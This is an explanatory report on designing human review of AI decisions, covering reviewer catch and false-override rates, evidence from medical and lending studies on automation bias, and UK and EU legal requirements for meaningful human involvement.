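# Designing human review of AI decisions: which cases to review, what reviewers need to see, and how much time they require

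## What is human review of an AI decision?

Human review of an AI decision means that a person examines an AI system's output about one case and can change that output. The case may be a scan, an insurance claim, a loan application or a fraud alert. If the reviewer replaces the output with a different one, this is called an override. A clerk who reads a refusal but can't reverse it isn't reviewing in this sense, and neither is an engineer who retrains the model without examining individual cases.

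The engineer's work is part of what researchers call human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, a person corrects a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist fixes one patient's AI-generated report. In the systemic layer, developers watch results over days or weeks and repair the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce legal and contractual duties. Human review is the case-by-case part of oversight, though developers and compliance officers can also learn a good deal from its records.

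Reviewing a decision is a different job from making it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians moving from "decision-maker to AI reviewer". They accept, reject or revise a draft diagnosis or patient message instead of writing it from scratch. The agency warns that this arrangement assumes people review effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

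### Before the decision takes effect, after it, and on appeal

A person can step in at different stages of an AI decision, and the stage determines which mistakes they can catch. Draft guidance from the ICO (2026), Britain's data protection regulator, distinguishes these stages. The ICO consulted on the draft until 29 May.

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO's page on automated decision-making (ADM), calls review before a decision takes effect "human involvement". The reviewer must be involved while the outcome can still change and must have the authority to change it.

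The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) uses "human intervention" for a human review that follows an automated decision, at the request of the person concerned. In an appeal, the person also argues that the decision is wrong, often with evidence that the system never had. Under the guidance, people may use all these rights at once, so a bank might well handle a request for review and an appeal through the same form.

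Organisations can also review finished decisions without waiting for a complaint, for instance through a random audit. The ICO doesn't accept spot checks as a substitute for human intervention, because the person affected doesn't initiate them.

Review on request tends to miss errors that benefit the customer. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system decides by itself whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and a person reviews the decision only if the customer challenges it. Customers are unlikely to complain about a limit that is too high, so reviewers will see some of the system's wrong refusals but almost none of its wrong approvals.

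### A mammogram and a refused loan

The Swedish MASAI trial, which began in 2021, gives an unusually full account of the route one mammogram takes. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe it. The AI system scored each woman's images from 1 to 10. A score of 1 to 9 sent them to one radiologist and a score of 10 sent them to two. (Double reading usually means that two people judge the same case independently. Here the second radiologist could see what the first had concluded, as is normal in that region.)

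The radiologist knew the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious spots, but the radiologist first read the images without the marks and then with them. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, radiologists were instructed to recall the woman unless the alarm was obviously false. In a doubtful case, the radiologist could call a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together whether to recall her. Of the 39,996 women in the AI group, the radiologists recalled 861, and screening found cancer in 244.

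All of that review happened before any decision took effect. A wrong all-clear shows up much later, if the woman is diagnosed with cancer before her next screening or within two years of her last one. Doctors call this an interval cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the trial's AI group.

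German screening sites used a different order, described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). Two radiologists read each examination independently, and those who chose the AI viewer made their first reading without its warning. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspect region outlined, and the radiologist accepted or rejected it. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. If either reader found something suspicious, the examination went to a consensus conference with a head radiologist. If necessary, the woman was then recalled for further imaging and perhaps a biopsy.

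Suppose someone in the EU applies online for consumer credit and the lender's system rejects the application within seconds, without anyone looking at it. Under Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the lender must tell the applicant about the refusal without delay. It must also tell them that the assessment used automated processing, that they have a right to human assessment, and how to contest the decision. The applicant can then ask for a clear explanation, give their own view, and request a review of both the creditworthiness assessment and the decision. These rules started to apply on 20 November 2026, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026) by the Austrian retail association Handelsverband.

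A person at the lender then opens the file. The Directive doesn't specify how this person should work, but the ICO's draft guidance in Britain is fairly specific about the equivalent reviewer, who should have all the relevant data the system used and anything the applicant has sent in, and should keep a record of how the review went. The lender has a month to act on the request, or up to three months if it is complex. The applicant has a right to the review but not to the loan, and under the Directive the lender may still lend only if the assessment indicates that the applicant will probably repay.

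Every woman in the Swedish trial had at least one radiologist look at her images, whereas a person reviews the loan applicant's case only if the applicant asks.

### The basic measures

The AI's error rate is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The reviewers' catch rate is the share of those wrong outputs that they correct, and their false override rate is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the research literature's terms for the corresponding failures, over-reliance for accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance for rejecting correct advice.

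Neither the catch rate nor the false override rate means much alone. In a yes-or-no decision, a reviewer who reverses everything catches every error, and one who approves everything never makes a false override. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes that a test of how well people catch AI errors must also measure whether they leave correct output alone.

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each output, which estimates how likely that output is to be right. A system is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 outputs with a score of 90% are right. Some scores look like confidence scores but measure something else. The Swedish mammography score sorted examinations into ten groups of roughly equal size, so a 10 meant "in the riskiest tenth". Screening detected cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women. Even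 if all of them had scored 10, only about 6 in 100 women with that score would have had a detected cancer.

Prevalence is the share of cases in a batch that contain what the reviewer is looking for. In the German study it was 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a radiologist who cleared everybody would be right 99.4% of the time but would find no cancer. For the same reason, a lender would want the error, catch and false override rates separately for refusals and approvals.

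Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The AHRQ associates it particularly with time pressure and heavy workloads, and describes a related problem, complacency, in which people monitor a system poorly because it so rarely fails. Automation bias lowers the catch rate. It also tends to lower the false override rate, because reviewers who accept more of the machine's outputs override fewer correct ones.

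### How many errors remain after review

Call the AI's error rate p, the catch rate d and the false override rate f. After review, two kinds of error are left. Some are AI errors that the reviewer missed, a share p(1 − d) of all decisions. The others are correct outputs that the reviewer spoiled, a share (1 − p)f. The error rate after review is therefore

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 3% of them wrong. A reviewer checks them all, fixes 60% of the errors, and wrongly changes 2% of the correct decisions. The reviewer fixes 18 of the AI's 30 errors, leaving 12, but introduces about 19 new ones among the 970 correct decisions. Review therefore raises the total from 30 errors to about 31, even though the reviewer caught most of the AI's errors and rarely changed a correct decision.

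Review lowers the number of errors only if it removes more errors, pd, than it adds, (1 − p)f. This is true when p > f/(d + f). With these numbers, the break-even error rate is 0.02/0.62, or 3.2%. An AI with a lower error rate would make fewer mistakes without this reviewer, though review could still be worthwhile because a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall are not equally bad.

The same reviewer looks very different next to a weaker or a stronger AI:

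| AI errors per 1,000 decisions | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Total after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 30 | 12 | 19 | 31 |
| 100 | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| 250 | 100 | 15 | 115 |

The table assumes that reviewers perform equally well in every row, but real reviewers' performance varies. If they become complacent as the AI improves, the catch rate in the top row would be lower than 60%. In the 30-error row, raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% would prevent 6 errors, while halving the false override rate to 1% would prevent almost 10.

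Human review increased errors in an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 240 members of the public judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right exactly 75% of the time. They overrode the AI correctly in 9.7% of all trials and wrongly in 20.8%, which raised the error rate from 25% to 36%. Their catch rate was about 39% and their false override rate about 28%. By the break-even formula, the AI would have had to be wrong more than about 42% of the time for these reviewers to reduce errors. The study excluded car dealers and appraisers, so its figures are weak evidence of how professionals such as radiologists or loan officers would perform.

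The two rates also moved together in the experiment. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict caught 44% of its errors and wrongly overruled 32% of its correct answers. Those who saw the most detailed display caught only 35% of the errors but wrongly overruled 23% of the correct answers. Their total error rate was lower, at 33% compared with 38%, so a manager who tracked only the catch rate would have picked the worse display.

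The break-even rule is simpler when the reviewer judges the case afresh and is right equally often whatever the AI said. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves this version for deferral, which means passing a case from the AI to a person instead of deciding it automatically. Deferring a group of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases. The AI's average accuracy across all its work doesn't affect this comparison, because a model that is excellent overall can still be poor on the cases it defers. In the paper's environmental case study, the predicted break-even reviewer accuracy was 93.05%, and the measured one was between 90% and 95%.

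### Two standards of success

The break-even rule compares the reviewed decision with the AI alone. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) propose that review may count as successful if the reviewed decision either beats the AI alone or is at least no worse than what the person achieves unaided. Their experiment with physicians and heart sounds produced failures by both standards.

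Reviewed decisions can be better than the AI's alone but worse than the person's alone, or the reverse, because the AI and the unaided person may differ widely in skill. For example, loan officers might get 10% of applications wrong without AI and have the catch and false override rates in the table. With an AI that errs 3% of the time, the reviewed decisions are wrong 3.1% of the time, which is far better than the officers alone and slightly worse than the AI alone. With an AI that errs 25% of the time, the reviewed decisions are wrong 11.5% of the time. The officers have corrected more than half of the AI's mistakes, but applicants would still have done better if the officers had never seen its output. This can happen even when officers are competent, because they may abandon a judgement they would have got right after seeing the AI's wrong answer.

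The formula can't be used for the second comparison because it doesn't include the unaided error rate. How people do without the AI has to be measured separately, as the Swedish trial did with a control group in which radiologists read mammograms the ordinary way. Gommers and colleagues report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without, with the same rate of false alarms. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it tests only the second standard.

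Which comparison matters more depends on what the organization would realistically do otherwise. If a bank would otherwise automate the decision completely, it needs to know whether its reviewers do better than the AI. A hospital that would otherwise rely on doctors alone needs to know whether patients are any worse off than before. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" only for the most demanding result, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

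### What a review specification has to settle

"A person will check it" leaves nearly all of this open. A usable specification answers at least these questions:

- Which cases go to a person: all of them, the ones with low confidence scores, every adverse decision (one that goes against the person concerned), or only those where somebody objects?
- Does the review come before the decision takes effect, after it, or on appeal?
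- What does the reviewer see, and does the AI's answer appear before or after the reviewer has formed a view?
- What may the reviewer do? This covers the power to override, any second opinion an override needs, and who decides when two reviewers disagree.
- How many minutes does one case get, and how many cases can one person take in a day?
- What must reviewers know about the subject and about the AI's typical mistakes, and how do they learn it?
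- How will the organisation find the errors its reviewers miss? Random audits are one way. Seeded cases, which have known answers and sit unannounced in the queue, are another.
- Which standard of success applies, and what error, catch and false override rates would lead the organisation to change the review or drop it?

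## Does a human reviewer make AI decisions better?

People usually decide better with an AI's advice than without it, but the AI alone would often have done better still. The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, so the combination can be compared with either one alone. In over 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to human review.

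The meta-analysis reports its results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a medium to large difference. But they scored 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone, which was a small but statistically significant difference.

Whether a human reviewer helps depends largely on whether people or the AI are better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy on each task. People correctly classified 55% of hotel reviews as fake or genuine on their own and 69% with the AI's help, which was still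 worse than the AI alone. On bird pictures, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they didn't test this.

If the pattern still holds, it weakens the case for review as a permanent safeguard. AI systems have improved greatly since mid-2023, so a person's changes probably now make the result worse, on average, for more tasks.

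Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone when people had to choose between fixed options (effect size −0.27), as they do when deciding whether to approve a loan or recall a patient. Combinations did slightly better when people produced open-ended content (+0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average.

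Human–AI combinations may do better when people learn the right answers as they work. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions with this kind of feedback. Combinations scored 0.12 above the better of the human or AI alone with feedback, and 0.17 below without it. The evidence is tentative, because neither figure is clearly different from zero and none of the papers compared feedback with no feedback experimentally. It's also unclear how much feedback would help a bank, since a lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid.

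### Doctors, AI, and doctors with AI

Medical studies of people working with AI look very positive if the only comparison is with doctors working alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 87 made this comparison and 76 of those favoured people with AI. Most measured performance on a task rather than what happened to patients. In the more recent *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it.

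The results look less favourable when doctors using AI are compared with the AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an early trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases, some with access to GPT-4, a 2023 language model, and some without. The doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a newer randomized trial by Everett and colleagues, in which an AI gave either the first or the second opinion. Doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

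*RareLens* (2026) tested an AI system for rare diseases. The system alone succeeded at every stage in 21.3% of cases, compared with 10.0% for doctors using it and 0.8% for unaided doctors. Doctors did much better with the system than without it, but they still succeeded less than half as often as the system alone.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 US doctors real questions that generalists had sent to specialists, and asked for a management plan for each. Every doctor did two cases with conventional resources, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. The doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but worse than many AI systems alone. They often left out valuable recommendations that the AI had made. Adding these to the doctors' plans would have made them better than either the doctors' original plans or the AI's.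 But this calculation adds only the recommendations that specialists had judged appropriate, and a doctor at work doesn't know in advance which those are.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out that some scoring systems penalise omissions more than unnecessary tests or referrals, so a model can score well by listing everything. In that study, nine primary care doctors followed guidelines 50.5% of the time before reading the AI's recommendations and 70.0% after. On specialist cases, adherence doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. The doctors often adopted only some of the AI's suggestions, which may be sensible in a clinic even where it lowers their scores.

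The clearest recent case of doctors improving on an AI involves sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that recommends how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give. Its recommendations looked better overall than the treating doctors' decisions in the records of 6,928 past patients, but this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case. The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians six complex cases. A physician who always followed the system's recommendation would have made an optimal choice 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw the recommendation and decided for themselves chose optimally 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for unaided physicians. The difference between the two groups of physicians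 wasn't statistically significant, so the study is stronger evidence that physicians can correct bad advice than that the advice helped them.

When the AI's advice was poor, physicians often adjusted it rather than ignoring it, picking a treatment one step away from the recommended one, such as a little more fluid or a little less medication. These adjusted plans were optimal far more often than plans further from the recommendation. A review screen that offers only "accept" and "reject" would make this kind of correction harder.

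The table lists the studies with all three figures. Each study uses its own measure, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Diagnosing complex written cases | 74% | 92% | 76% | Sánchez |
| Handling rare-disease cases from start to finish | 0.8% | 21.3% | 10.0% | *RareLens* |
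| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Treating complex sepsis | 47.1% | 31.8% | 56.3% | Sivaraman and colleagues |

The AI outperformed the people in the first three rows and did worse than them in the last two. The sepsis system would have been in the first group if the researchers had looked only at its average performance. A hospital therefore needs these figures for the cases its reviewers will see, which may be much harder than average.

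Most of these doctors used AI as an adviser and could ignore it. A reviewer who instead edits the AI's finished plan might keep more of its good ideas, but also more of its bad ones.

### When doctors follow the advice

Doctors change their decisions after seeing AI advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors watched a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. They answered four multiple-choice questions and could revise each answer after seeing GPT-4's advice. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw a white male patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient.

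The researchers in this trial randomized only which patient each doctor saw. Every doctor received the AI's advice, so part of the improvement could come from having a second chance to think. Many of the gains came on the first question, about where to send the patient. Only 12% of the doctors initially chose the right answer, aspirin and a referral to the emergency department, which was also GPT-4's recommendation. The trial is good evidence that doctors will accept correct advice, at least in one case about chest pain, but not that they would reject wrong advice.

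In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists made a diagnosis, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. Each doctor corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initial errors. But the same openness to advice sometimes led them to give up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one.

The best-known experiment on how wrong AI advice affects reviewers is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

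| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | AI error rate at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

The last column applies the break-even formula, using the third column as the catch rate and 100% minus the second column as the false override rate. The supposed AI was wrong in 30% of the 40 test cases, so only the very experienced radiologists would have improved on it, and only slightly. The measure is harsh, though, because it counts rating a mammogram 1 ("negative") instead of 2 ("benign") as an error, even though neither rating suggests cancer.

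This experiment used no real AI, which limits what it can show. Sánchez notes that the share of wrong suggestions was far higher than in systems that hospitals use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. A real system's mistakes also aren't a random sample of possible mistakes. They may cluster on difficult images where the radiologist struggles too, or be so odd that anyone would notice them. We can't learn which from planted errors, and an experiment with 50 images can't show how trust develops over months of using the same software.

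The radiologists also never read the images without suggestions, a limitation that the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported, so the experiment can't show how well they would have done alone. The 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists may therefore reflect both help from right suggestions and harm from wrong ones.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Experience protected these readers much better than it protected the radiologists in the mammography experiment, but each group here had only three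 readers, so the difference is uncertain.

Reviewers may find it even harder to notice what an AI has missed. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This was another small study, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors. But the result suggests a risk in any workflow where the software flags only suspicious cases, because readers may assume an unmarked image is normal.

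Studies of real systems on ordinary cases show a milder effect. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainee radiologists reassessed 112 examinations with a commercial AI product. The trainees changed their rating in 9.7% of readings, and their sensitivity to suspicious findings rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, measured against two experts' agreed ratings. The study had no group that reread the images without AI, so it can't separate the software's effect from that of a second look.

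The Swedish screening trial is much stronger evidence that AI support raises sensitivity. These results are compatible with the alarming ones because wrong advice can do serious damage when it occurs but be uncommon enough that the system still helps overall. A reviewer's catch rate matters most when the AI starts to fail more often than usual, and an average taken while the AI was working well is weak evidence of how the reviewer will perform then.

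### Lending and discrimination

For lending, the most direct evidence comes from an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a loan or a job and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were members of the public, and the loan was a small stake in a game. The borrower received money that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. Professionals in the lending half earned whatever one of their chosen borrowers repaid.

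About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants with AI advice how their system worked, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

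The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair AI and the generic AI, and they didn't correct the generic AI's discrimination. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

Participants often rejected the AI's suggestions. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. They overrode it so often that they earned no more than the professionals without AI, and their choices still reflected the discrimination. A bank therefore can't take a high override rate as proof that its reviewers are catching unfair decisions.

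The participants' own preferences also affected their choices, about equally with or without AI. In follow-up interviews, they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing this guidance and regularly checking the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions.

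However, the professionals in the experiment saw only the six characteristics that the generic AI used: gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. They couldn't phone an applicant, read a bank statement or ask about a gap in employment. So the results apply to reviewers who can add only their own judgement of the same data. The stakes were also just a few euros, and the professionals were choosing between two people, which is different from deciding whether one person can afford a loan.

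### What reviewers can add

The interviewed professionals thought their main contribution was understanding an applicant's particular situation, which the experiment left out. That understanding is probably the best argument for review. A loan officer may learn that a drop in income was due to parental leave that has now ended, and a doctor may know that a patient won't take a drug that made them ill last year. If the AI never received this information, improving the model won't supply it. But the argument works only if reviewers have such information and the time to use it. A clerk who spends a few seconds looking at the same fields as the model is much more like the participants in the lending experiment.

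People and AI systems also make different mistakes, even with the same information. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because their errors tended to cancel out. The study's setup differs somewhat from review, in which one person sees the AI's answer and may be swayed by it. But the result suggests that people can hold useful information about a case even when they are less accurate overall, and that some of the losses in the experiments come from how the human and AI judgements are combined.

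Professionals don't accept everything AI offers them in real work either. Some hospitals use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, which staff can edit, send or discard. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used the drafts only 19.4% of the time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in other real-world pilots, and that clinicians nearly always needed to edit a draft before sending it. These figures don't measure how often staff catch the AI's errors, because a clinician can rewrite a draft's greeting and still miss a wrong dose.

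The last argument for review is that it makes a named person responsible for the decision. A patient or borrower can ask that person to explain the decision and correct it, which has value even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the software. Responsibility may also improve the review itself. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that automation bias can decrease when users feel accountable for their own decisions, though the mammography experiment didn't test this.

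Being responsible for a decision can put reviewers in a difficult position, though. Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one. Sánchez supports the advice that doctors should record their reasons for accepting or rejecting an AI's recommendation, and that "the system said so" shouldn't count as one.

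## When is human review required, and what counts as review?

A British bank may let a computer refuse a loan on its own, as long as the applicant can then ask a person to review the decision. In the EU, the same refusal is unlawful unless one of three exceptions applies. No US federal rule requires a person to review a loan refusal, but many American health insurers need a clinician's decision before they can deny a treatment as medically unnecessary. Laws that require review are much more detailed about what the reviewer must be able to do than about how many errors they must catch.

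### The UK's test for meaningful involvement

Britain relaxed its rules on 5 February 2026. Until then, the law generally banned fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, apart from a few narrow exceptions. It now allows many more of them, with safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. (DUAA is the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made the change.)

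The new rules apply to a significant decision if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Under the ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026, automatically refusing an online credit application is significant, and freezing someone's bank account over suspected fraud can be. The guidance also lists insurance and access to medical treatment as things to consider.

Decisions that use health data face stricter limits. An organisation can fully automate a significant decision based at least partly on health data only if either the person explicitly consents, or a contract or law provides the basis and a recognised public-interest condition also applies. A British hospital or health insurer will therefore often need to involve a person in the decision, while a lender that uses only financial data can automate the decision and offer a review afterwards.

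For involvement to be meaningful, the ICO says the person should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Influence and authority overlap, and the guidance doesn't explain the difference. A clerk who can recommend a change but needs a manager to approve it arguably has influence but not authority.

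The person should meet these criteria for every decision. Ad hoc spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions will have had no human involvement. The person also has to be involved before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. That counts as meaningful involvement, even though the manager relies entirely on data the system collected.

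The ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Its guidance says that human involvement "must" come before the decision is applied and "must" be more than a token gesture, but it introduces the five criteria with "should". So an organisation could in principle defend a different arrangement, though it would have to explain why the involvement was still meaningful.

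Many organisations may already be making decisions with too little human involvement to count as review. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports that the regulator found many employers who use automation in recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions.

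The ICO doesn't appear to have published a final version yet. Its list of guidance in development gives a due date of "Winter 2026", and an ICO report on online advertising dated 13 November 2026 still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the older guidance available in the meantime. It also says the new guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, which Rijo notes the ICO will consider when enforcing the law. An organisation designing its review process now should expect some details to change.

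### EU data protection law and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

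This leaves a loophole. If a credit agency calculates a score and a bank employee refuses the loan because of it, the agency can say it made no decision, and the bank can say a person made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for an applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked for information about the score, SCHUFA explained only in broad terms how it worked.

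The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The referring German court had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores. If only the lender's final step had counted as the decision, the applicant would have had trouble getting an explanation, because the lender generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

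A loan officer who nearly always follows the score therefore doesn't take the process outside Article 22. The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. A bank would be in a better position if its officers considered evidence not used in the score and its records showed that they sometimes reached a different conclusion. The judgment concerned credit, but the same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that an insurer buys from another company.

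Regulators enforce Article 22. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million, partly for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. The system suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier: "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human." The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

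### The AI Act: oversight of the system

The GDPR regulates how an organisation reaches a decision about someone, while the EU's AI Act regulates the AI system and the organisation that uses it. The Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used to assess people's creditworthiness and those used to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. Many AI-based medical devices are high-risk too. The Act exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from the credit category, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't explicitly include claims handling by private insurers.

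Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

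Neither article generally requires a person to review every decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A lender might therefore satisfy Article 14 with staff who monitor the scoring system and can intervene, while its refusals still count as solely automated under the GDPR. A lender could also fail Article 14 even though its decisions are not solely automated, if loan officers decide every case properly but the software gives them no way to recognise a malfunction.

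None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them because the technical standards and assessment bodies that companies need weren't ready. The law firm COBALT gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as creditworthiness assessment (originally 2 August 2026) and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027). *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists 11 changes to the Act, none of which alters Article 14 or 26, though one softens the separate duty to teach staff about AI.

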